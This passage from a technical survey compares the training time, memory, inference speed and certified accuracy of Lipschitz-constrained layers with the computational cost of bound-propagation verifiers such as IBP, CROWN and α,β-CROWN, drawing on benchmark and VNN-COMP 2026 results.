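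Each network trained for a fixed time of 2, 10 or 24 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, rather than for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data). A slow layer therefore gets fewer epochs, as it would for a user with a limited budget. According to the technical appendix, 1-Lipschitz networks improve so slowly that training them to convergence is usually impractical.

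The appendix lists how many epochs fit into two hours, which gives the following times per epoch on CIFAR-10, in seconds.

| Layer | 1.6M parameters | 6.3M | 25M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 8.6 | 9.0 | 14 | 37 |
| AOL | 8.6 | 9.4 | 20 | 87 |
| SLL | 9.8 | 10 | 20 | 91 |
| SOC | 19 | 21 | 36 | 94 |
| BCOP | 57 | 58 | 77 | 300 |
| Cayley | 20 | 34 | 103 | 424 |
| LOT | 32 | 106 | 655 | too large |

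(BCOP uses fewer free parameters than the column headings suggest, because it builds each kernel from smaller matrices.)

For most of the layers, increasing the network from 1.6 to 6.3 million parameters hardly changes the time per epoch, because the smallest network leaves much of the GPU idle. CPL scales best. Its largest network has 64 times as many parameters as its smallest but takes only 4.3 times as long.

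AOL takes about as long as CPL at the smallest network size and more than twice as long at the largest. According to the formulas, this is because AOL's rescaling takes more work relative to the convolution as image resolution falls and the number of channels rises through the network. In the largest network, one group of layers handles 4-by-4 images with 1,024 channels, where the rescaling takes 2.25 times as much work as the convolution, even for a batch of 256. CPL's work on the weights stays at 0.4% of a standard convolution at every depth.

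BCOP trains more slowly than its operation count suggests. In the example layer, the formulas give BCOP fewer operations on the weights than AOL, but BCOP's smallest network takes more than six times as long per epoch as AOL's. A plausible reason is that BCOP runs many small matrix multiplications one after another, which uses a GPU inefficiently.

SOC's training overhead comes partly from the backward pass, which has to compute a separate weight gradient for every convolution in the series (Singla and Feizi, 2022, *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*). Singla and Feizi use the kernel's skew symmetry to approximate these gradients with less computation, which cuts the time per epoch by more than 30% in networks with many SOC layers, with no loss in performance.

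The largest network in the benchmark needs too much memory to train with LOT. Training stores intermediate results for the backward pass, and LOT's Newton iterations produce about $4s^2c^2t$ such numbers per layer. In the example layer, this comes to 671 million numbers, or 2.7 GB at four bytes each. The largest network has twenty 3-by-3 convolutions, and each needs the same amount because the number of channels doubles whenever the side of the image halves. The iterations would therefore take about 54 GB, and with the rest of the network added, the total did not fit into 80 GB.

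A smaller batch doesn't help, since none of this memory depends on the number of images. The researchers got the network to fit in memory by cutting the iterations from ten to two, but its accuracy was too low to be competitive.

According to the formulas, processing the same layer's weights takes about 100 MB of memory for Cayley and 12 MB for AOL. SOC needs little memory for its weights, but it has to store the outputs of all five convolutions in its series, which take about five times as much memory as a standard layer's output.

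### Running the trained network

After training, AOL and BCOP layers become standard convolutions and run at the same speed. CPL, SLL and SOC layers are slower in proportion to the number of convolutions they apply.

The speed of the Fourier-based layers is harder to predict. Cayley has about twice LOT's throughput because it uses a Fourier transform for real numbers and skips half the frequencies. Per image, it needs $k^2$ times fewer operations than a standard convolution, or nine times fewer for a 3-by-3 kernel. But in the measurements it was only as fast as CPL, which performs two full convolutions. Prach and colleagues attribute this to the software's special algorithm for small kernels, which can make ordinary convolutions up to 2.5 times faster.

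Inference takes much less memory than training, and during inference most of the layers need about as much as a standard convolution. Cayley and LOT need more, because they store a separate matrix for each frequency instead of one small kernel. For the example layer, a standard kernel takes about 2.4 MB, the Cayley matrices about 34 MB and the LOT matrices about 67 MB.

*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap. Its method constrains the entries of the kernel directly, using a condition related to the semidefinite programs behind LipSDP, and the finished layer is a standard convolution. On a laptop with an Intel i7 processor, this layer took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds to run, depending on the number of channels and the image size. The Cayley layer and Sandwich, another Fourier-based layer, took from around 10 milliseconds to more than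 10 seconds. The longer times could limit how often a robot's control loop updates.

This seems to conflict with the A100 measurements, in which Cayley was about as fast as CPL. Caching probably accounts for much of the difference, though the hardware also differed. Pauli and colleagues say Fourier-domain evaluation requires matrix inversions at inference time, whereas the A100 benchmark stored the inverted matrices beforehand. By the formulas above, recomputing Cayley's weights for a single image takes 28 times as many operations as a standard convolution in the example layer, and inversions tend to run less efficiently than convolutions. Anyone deploying one of these layers should check that the code caches its weights before concluding that the layer is slow.

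### Certified accuracy for a fixed training budget

The next table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with each layer at whichever network size did best.

| Layer | CIFAR-10, 2 hours | CIFAR-10, 24 hours | CIFAR-100, 24 hours | Tiny ImageNet, 24 hours | Imagenette, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 61.6% | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
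| LOT | 59.6% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | no result |
| SLL | 59.8% | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 57.9% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 57.9% | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 58.1% | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, SOC beats CPL only at the longer training times. CPL reaches 61.6% after two hours of training, slightly more than AOL, BCOP or Cayley reach after 24 hours. The tables don't include the variation across repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one layer is better than another.

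A larger network can do worse when training time is fixed. SOC's best CIFAR-10 result came from its 25-million-parameter network. After two hours, its 100-million-parameter network had completed only 77 epochs and certified 46.2%, compared with 60.3% for the smaller one. LOT did best with 6.3 million parameters, and its 25-million-parameter network was still six points behind after 24 hours.

SOC and LOT are slow layers but both did well, so speed alone does not explain the ranking. The technical appendix suggests that the most important factor is how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC all have the form "input plus a correction", so they can do this by making the correction small. AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, while BCOP and Cayley have neither property. When MaxMin alternates with layers far from the identity, it tends to make the outputs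 for different images more alike. This brings the class scores closer together, which reduces the margins and therefore the certified radii.

The results for Imagenette depend on how a layer's compute changes with image size. AOL, BCOP, CPL and SLL compute a kernel or a rescaling, which takes little time compared with the convolution on large images. SOC has to run its whole series over each large image, and it falls from first place on CIFAR-10 to fourth on Imagenette. The Imagenette certificates also cover only very small changes. For a 256-by-256 image, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of one brightness level in up to 1,296 of the 196,608 colour values.

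The training budgets exclude the time spent finding good settings. For most combinations of layer, size and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay, training for two hours with each. This took 32 GPU-hours per combination, more than the longest final run. Some runs also failed. CPL is sensitive to its starting weights, and numerical errors ruined its 6.3-million-parameter network on CIFAR-100 in both the 10-hour and 24-hour runs.

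The researchers also left out some layers, including ECO and Sandwich. Using ECO's published code, they found by power iteration that the layer's norms were not 1, so certificates that assume a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be invalid. With Sandwich, the gradients reaching the earliest layers were about half a million times smaller than those at the output, and the early layers barely trained.

Based on all the measurements, Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best general choice, and also for higher-resolution images. They suggest SOC for users with plenty of computing power and no strict time limits, and AOL or BCOP when inference time is crucial.

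The advice about inference time is based on comparing layers in networks of the same size. But on CIFAR-10, the smallest CPL network certified 62.5% of the test images, while AOL's best result was 61.5%, from a network with 64 times as many parameters. Even with two convolutions per layer, the small CPL network does about 1/32 of the large AOL network's convolution work. A user who needs fast answers on data like CIFAR-10 would do better with a small CPL network than with a large AOL one. On Tiny ImageNet, though, AOL's best result was slightly better than CPL's.

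### Cheaper orthogonal layers

Several later papers try to keep the advantages of orthogonal layers while using fewer computing resources. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) focus on strided convolutions, which modern networks use to reduce an image's resolution. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time, so its output has half the height and width of its input.

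Most orthogonal layers do not support strides directly. They emulate a stride of $s$ by rearranging each $s$-by-$s$ patch of the image into extra channels, which multiplies the number of channels by $s^2$. The computation needed to make the weights orthogonal grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it rises by a factor of $s^6$, or 64 for a stride of 2.

Their layer, AOC, avoids the rearrangement by merging two kernels into one. One is an orthogonal kernel without a stride, built with BCOP. The other is as wide as the stride, so its windows never overlap, and reshaping it into an orthogonal matrix is enough to make its convolution orthogonal. The merged kernel runs as an ordinary strided convolution.

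Boissin and colleagues report that training on the full ImageNet dataset with AOC took only about 10% longer than training an unconstrained network. BCOP's construction therefore doesn't have to be as slow as it was on CIFAR-10. Building the kernel takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the images, so it accounts for a smaller share of the training time when the images are large. Layers that work in the Fourier domain must instead transform every image, which takes a great deal of computation at ImageNet's usual resolution of 224 by 224.

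Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, stay in the Fourier domain but simplify the work on the weights. Their BRO layer uses

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ is a free matrix with $c$ rows and a smaller number $n$ of columns. If $V$ has a single column, $W$ is a reflection in a mirror perpendicular to that column, and a reflection preserves every distance. With more columns, it reverses several directions at once. The layer only has to invert an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. If $n$ is a quarter of $c$, this takes about 1/64 as many operations as inverting a $c$-by-$c$ matrix.

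BRO uses no iterations, so training takes less time and memory than with LOT. It is also faster than SOC at inference because it does not evaluate a series of convolutions. However, a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, though in experiments deep networks of BRO layers performed about as well as networks of LOT or SOC layers.

Avoiding iterations also makes the certificate more reliable. SOC truncates an infinite series, so its layers can have a norm slightly above 1. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's Newton iterations can fail badly for some weights. When they trained from a common random initialization, LOT produced layers that were not orthogonal, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

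Changes in architecture and training data have narrowed the accuracy differences between layers. Lai and colleagues trained networks with several types of layer on CIFAR-10 plus extra images generated by a diffusion model. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 76.4% with LOT, 76.8% with SLL, 77.7% with Cayley, 78.2% with SOC and 78.3% with BRO. In the 24-hour benchmark, the four older layers had ranged from 61.1% to 66.3%, with Cayley last. The newer networks' different architecture and additional data added at least 11 points for each of those four. The choice of layer changed accuracy by less than two points, so the compute each layer needs becomes a stronger reason to prefer one over another.

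### LipNeXt: putting the constraint in the optimizer

All these layers use computation to turn free parameters into valid weights. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes this step. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and each update moves each one to another orthogonal matrix.

An ordinary gradient step adds a correction to the weights, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies by a rotation instead:

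1. Compute the gradient of the loss as usual.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that would take the matrix $X$ away from the set of orthogonal matrices.
3. Convert the remainder into a small skew-symmetric matrix $A$, scaled by the learning rate.
4. Replace $X$ with $X\exp(A)$. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

SOC relies on the same property but applies the exponential to the layer's whole kernel, so it needs many terms of the series. In LipNeXt, the exponential describes only the change made by one update. Large networks train with small learning rates, so $A$ is small and $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ is usually accurate enough. The method adds terms when $A$ is larger and computes the full exponential only when $A$ is very large. Hu and colleagues say the extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update. The forward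 and backward passes contain no conversion.

Shortening the series to three terms introduces a small error: a rotation by an angle $\theta$ also stretches vectors by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\theta^4/4}$. At $\theta=0.03$ the stretch is only about one part in ten million, but every update lengthens vectors and none shortens them, so the errors can build up. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. This requires a singular value decomposition, which would be too slow to run at every update. Without this replacement step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

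The optimizer works on square matrices and cannot handle convolution kernels directly, so the network has no ordinary convolutions. Instead, it combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels of the image one position up, down, left or right, which takes no multiplications. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels between shifts. Using shifts limits the network less than it appears to, because Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

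The network also does not use attention, the central operation in transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with BRONet and LiResNet on ImageNet. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. LiResNet, from 2023, estimates its layer norms by power iteration and penalizes them in the loss. The times are for a machine with eight H100 GPUs. None of these networks used generated images, and the LipNeXt results for the two radii come from separately trained models.

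| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 37.6% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet and takes 15% less time per epoch. This is partly because LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. An epoch of the larger LipNeXt takes about 2.4 GPU-hours.

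Larger models do better, but with diminishing returns. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time and added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Extra training data can help as much, with far less compute per pass. BRONet reached 40.7% when generated images were added to its training set, slightly more than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt achieved without them.

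More parameters also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 71.2% at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for a BRONet of similar size, and one with 256 million certified 73.2%. With generated data and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 81.7%. But at the larger radius of 108/255, the 136-million-parameter AOL network from 2022 still had the highest certified accuracy among the networks trained without generated data, at 49.0% compared with 45.9% for the better LipNeXt. AOL's ordinary accuracy was lower, at 71.6% compared with 81.5%.

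A billion-parameter network also takes more compute to run after training. Certifying an image still takes one forward pass, but the network applies much larger matrices at each position of the image than BRONet does. Hu and colleagues report no inference times, but going from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time per epoch, so certifying an image with the larger network probably takes about twice as long too.

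## Bound propagation: carrying sets of values through the network

Bound propagation certifies an input by computing bounds on every neuron's value that hold for all allowed perturbations of that input. If the output bounds guarantee that the predicted class scores higher than every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. The network needs no special layers or stored constant, but the bounds must be recomputed for every new input.

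### Intervals

The cheapest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. It stores these as a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns them into

$$c' = Wc+b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with its minus signs removed. The radii can only add up, because each incoming value might move in whichever direction does the most harm. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval and takes the new midpoint as the centre.

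For example, a network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that compute $x+2$ and $x$. Its output, the predicted class's lead over a rival, is the ReLU of the first neuron minus the ReLU of the second.

1. The linear layer gives centres of 2 and 0, both with radius 1.
2. The ReLU leaves the first interval at 1 to 3 and cuts the other from −1 to 1 down to 0 to 1, which has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5.
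3. The output has centre $2-0.5=1.5$ and radius $1+0.5=1.5$, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.

The true output ranges only from 1 to 2, so the prediction is safe, but IBP can't rule out a tie. A lead of 0 would need $x=-1$ for the first neuron and $x=1$ for the second. IBP allows this impossible combination because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same input.

The error compounds with depth. Suppose a network has no activations and every layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees. Each rotation multiplies the interval radii by $\sqrt2$. After eight layers the values are back where they started, but the intervals are 16 times too wide. By contrast, the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1.

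IBP does two matrix products per layer instead of one, so it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. It stores two numbers per neuron. The user also needs an ordinary forward pass to get the prediction, because the interval's centre is not the network's output. In the example, the network outputs 2 at $x=0$, while the centre is 1.5.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Its best-known form is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). The method encloses each activation function between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$ and always has the same sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and needs no approximation. If the sign can change, the neuron is called unstable, and the lines are

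$$a\,v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The method then works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound:

1. Write the lead over a rival class as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Substitute the formula for the layer before, and repeat until only the network's input is left.

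The result is a bound of the form $A\cdot x+d$ that holds for every allowed input. Over an L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, its smallest value is $A\cdot x_0+d-\epsilon\|A\|_1$. For an L2 ball, $\|A\|_2$ replaces $\|A\|_1$.

In the two-neuron example, the first ReLU is always active. The second has a negative weight, so we replace it with its upper line $(x+1)/2$. The lead is then at least $x+2-(x+1)/2=x/2+3/2$, which is never below 1. This bound equals the exact minimum and certifies the input, which IBP could not do.

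The slope $a$ is a free choice, but it affects the upper limit on the lead here, which is 3 with $a=0$ and 2 with $a=1$. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and each step requires another round of bound propagation.

### Counting the multiplications

Drawing the lines requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. CROWN gets them by running the same backward substitution from each of these neurons, which accounts for nearly all of its computation.

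Take a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $n$ inputs. To bound layer $k$, the method starts with that layer's $n\times n$ weight matrix and multiplies it by the matrices of the $k-1$ earlier layers in turn. Each product takes $n^3$ multiplications, so all the hidden layers together take

$$\big(0+1+\dots+(L-1)\big)\,n^3=\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\,n^3.$$

A forward pass takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications, so the method costs about $(L-1)n/2$ forward passes.

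A network with 1,000 input values, four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes requires six matrix products of $10^9$ multiplications each. The total for one input is about $6\times10^9$, about 1,500 times the 4 million in a forward pass. Bounding the leads over the nine rival classes adds less than 1%. The total doubles if the method keeps separate coefficients for lower and upper bounds, as it must when the two lines have different slopes. The earlier method Fast-Lin, a special case of CROWN, uses parallel lines and needs only one set.

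The derivation agrees with *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which finds that CROWN's complexity grows with the square of the number of layers. Li and colleagues list the complexity of such methods as $O(lw^3)$ for $l$ layers of width $w$. That figure covers substituting back once from a full layer, and repeating this for every layer multiplies it by $l$.

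GPUs compute large matrix products efficiently, so latency grows by a smaller factor than the number of multiplications. A GPU that sustains ten trillion multiplications per second would finish the example in 0.6 milliseconds. But if ordinary classification also keeps the GPU busy, throughput still falls by a factor of about 1,500.

### Memory and how to save it

The coefficients form an array with a row for each neuron being bounded and a column for each neuron in the layer the substitution has reached. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 16 by 16 values has 16,384 neurons. An array that links two such layers has 268 million entries and takes about 1 GB at four bytes per entry, compared with 64 KB for the output of one layer in an ordinary forward pass.

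The lines depend on the input's limits, so every image in a batch needs its own array. A batch of 75 images would need slightly more than the 80 GB of memory on an A100.

The rows are independent, so software can bound the neurons in groups, which lowers peak memory without adding multiplications. In a convolution, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, can store just the patches instead of the full array. The patches grow as the substitution passes through more layers, so this saves the most memory early in the substitution. Software can also compute quick interval bounds first and skip the neurons they show to be stable.

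Other methods accept looser bounds. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* describes Relaxed-CROWN-$v$, which substitutes back through at most $v$ layers and then inserts linear bounds it has already computed for an earlier layer. With $v=1$, the number of large products grows in proportion to depth, so a network with 20 hidden layers needs 19 instead of 190. The array of bounds also shrinks, because each neuron's bounds are then functions of the network's input. For 16,384 neurons and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, it goes from about 1 GB to 200 MB.

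CROWN-IBP goes further by using intervals for all the hidden layers and substituting backwards only from the output. In the example with four hidden layers, it substitutes nine rows instead of thousands, which reduces the computation from 1,500 forward passes to about 11.

### The convex dual method and BCP

Wong and Kolter derived nearly the same computation from optimization theory in 2018. The upper line and the two extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, enclose an unstable ReLU in a triangle. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the worst perturbation into a linear program, which solvers can handle exactly but slowly. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any valid solution of the dual, even one that isn't optimal, gives a sound bound. Wong and Kolter choose a solution that they can compute with a backward pass through the network.

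Their method needs limits for every hidden neuron, so in the example it also takes about 1,500 forward passes. According to Li and colleagues, dual and linear bounds are equally tight if they start from the same limits for the hidden layers, and solving the full linear program gives tighter bounds. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reduced the computation by estimating the bounds from random projections, which makes it grow linearly with the number of hidden neurons.

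Box constraint propagation (BCP; Lee and colleagues, 2020) combines intervals with a Lipschitz bound to certify L2 perturbations. At each layer it computes a box, as in IBP, and a ball whose radius comes from the layers' spectral norms. All reachable values lie in both, so the method searches only their overlap for the smallest lead. This excludes unreachable values that either set alone would include, such as those in the far corners of the box.

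| Method | Approximate cost for the example network, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin with a stored constant | 1 |
| Intervals (IBP) | 2 |
| Box and ball (BCP) | a few |
| Intervals inside, linear bounds from the output (CROWN-IBP) | 11 |
| Wong and Kolter's dual method | 1,500 |
| Linear bounds from every layer (CROWN) | 1,500 to 3,000 |

These are operation counts, not running times. Leino and colleagues considered the time and memory for training with BCP prohibitive in many cases.

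### Why exact answers are hard

All the methods so far are incomplete. A complete method has to decide whether any harmful perturbation exists, and for ReLU networks this question is NP-complete. It is in NP because one forward pass can check a proposed perturbation, and it is as hard as any problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable but may take any value from 0 to 1. A clause such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $s$" can become $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-p-q)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting all the clauses' values from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A second output is positive whenever some variable is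 neither 0 nor 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0, so checking whether such an input exists solves the original NP-complete problem.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and four of the competition tools solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. But the hardness also limits approximate methods. Li and colleagues report that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is at least a fixed fraction of the true radius.

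Better relaxations alone don't remove the obstacle. Some methods bound groups of neurons jointly, which captures dependencies that the triangle relaxation misses. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that these methods remain incomplete even when they bound all the neurons in a layer together as tightly as possible, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

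In their example, the values after the first ReLU layer fill a triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), plus two line segments that continue along the axes to (2,0) and (0,2). The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, which is at least 1 everywhere on this set. A convex set that contains (2,0) and (0,2) must also contain their midpoint (1,1), where the function is 0. The relaxation therefore can't prove any lower bound above 0.

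### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers avoid this by dividing the problem. In the two-neuron example, a single interval computation over the whole input range fails, but splitting the range at zero and running a quick interval computation on each half succeeds. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the other outputs 0, so the lead is at least 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron is at least 2 and the other at most 1, so the lead is again at least 1.

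The general procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of allowed inputs. If every lead is positive, the input is certified.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The ReLU is exactly linear in each.
3. Compute bounds for both subproblems and discard any in which every lead is positive.
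4. Keep splitting the rest until none are left, an attack finds a harmful perturbation, or time runs out.

Splitting every unstable neuron leaves only linear pieces, so the procedure is complete if it has enough time. With 20 unstable neurons, there could be up to $2^{20}$ pieces, or about a million, but good bounds let the verifier discard most of them early. For a network with only a few inputs, verifiers often split the input range instead of the neurons.

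The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses CROWN-style bounds with optimized slopes. It treats each split as an extra constraint, with a multiplier β that it can optimize along with the slopes. Each subproblem is therefore still a bound propagation, and the GPU can process many in parallel. The software can also add cutting planes, constraints that tighten the relaxation across several neurons, and it passes some smaller networks to a conventional integer-programming solver.

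### What complete verification takes per input

VNN-COMP runs the competing tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets a time limit for each of its instances, and these limits should total no more than six hours. An instance counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, running on a machine with a 24 GB A10G graphics card. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of these instances involve small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it solved 91% of the others. The table gives results for some of the benchmarks.

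| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
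| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its instances let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, yet more than a third of their instances went unsolved. The transformers' attention layers contain products and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

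On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN usually took about 19 seconds to prove an image robust for one of the two networks and 25 for the other. The easiest proofs took around 2.5 seconds, and finding a counterexample took about one second. Most ACAS Xu proofs took less than 3 seconds.

These shares don't apply to ordinary test images. The benchmark's designers removed the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images that plain CROWN could already certify, so the remaining images are harder than average. But they also used CROWN to train the CIFAR-100 networks, which makes those networks easier to verify than conventional ones.

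The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every instance with a known adversarial example, leaving few that could reveal a false proof. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten incorrect answers, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. Some errors of this kind come from rounding.

The competition also included SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimized slopes, and never branches. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so the lack of branching explains only part of the difference. On a set of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so some networks don't need branching.

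### What the expense buys

Bound propagation works on networks that weren't designed with a Lipschitz bound in mind. The auto_LiRPA library handles convolutions, residual connections, recurrent networks, transformers, and activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Even standard attention, which has no global Lipschitz bound, can have finite bounds over a small set of inputs. Bound propagation can also prove properties other than robustness. VNN-COMP includes checks that an aircraft component's predicted lifetime responds to sensor readings in the right direction, and that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable.

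Interval propagation also suits L-infinity perturbations because an L-infinity ball is a box, so the starting set is exact. For a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest box containing an L2 ball has corners $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. CROWN avoids this initial looseness because it can minimize its final linear bound directly over the L2 ball.

The user can also choose how much computing time to use on each input. A system can try intervals first, then linear bounds, then optimized slopes, and start branching only if all of these fail. With a Lipschitz margin, more computing time helps an input that fails the test only if the user computes a tighter constant.

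However, extra computation can't certify an input that isn't robust, and a verifier may exhaust its compute budget before it certifies one that is. Li and colleagues note that on normally trained networks, verifiers tend to either run for a very long time or return trivial bounds. As with Lipschitz margins, most of the improvement has to come from training.

### Training networks that are cheap to verify

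Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can make interval bounds tight, even though they had seemed too loose to be useful on large networks. At each training step, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score, and the loss function uses these worst-case scores. Training starts with a tiny perturbation radius and increases it gradually, because the bounds for a large radius are too loose early in training to guide learning.

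Networks trained this way beat those from more sophisticated methods on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. A training step takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary one. With narrow intervals, fewer neurons can change sign, so a verifier has fewer to split. If training narrows the intervals enough, the two-pass interval bound can certify the network without branching.

Keeping the intervals narrow lowers accuracy because it restricts the weights and so limits what the network can learn. Later methods therefore allow wider intervals. MTL-IBP, for example, mixes the worst-case interval loss with the loss on perturbations found by an attack. The network becomes more accurate, but its intervals are no longer tight, so certifying it again requires a computationally intensive verifier.

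A new benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how much computation this can take. Its designer trained six seven-layer convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
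| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The 66.0% is a strong result for this kind of perturbation. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to guarantee the same protection, and the best Lipschitz network trained without generated data in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 49.0% at 108/255. This comparison disadvantages Lipschitz networks, which are trained for L2 robustness, but it shows why a user worried about L-infinity attacks might accept the computation that bound propagation requires.

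The 2,994 timeouts alone used 832 hours of computing, or almost five weeks on one machine. Because the images that timed out may all be robust, the true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be as high as 72.6% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, despite its lower certified accuracy. In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances drawn from these six networks, but Ladner and colleagues had deliberately included many hard cases.

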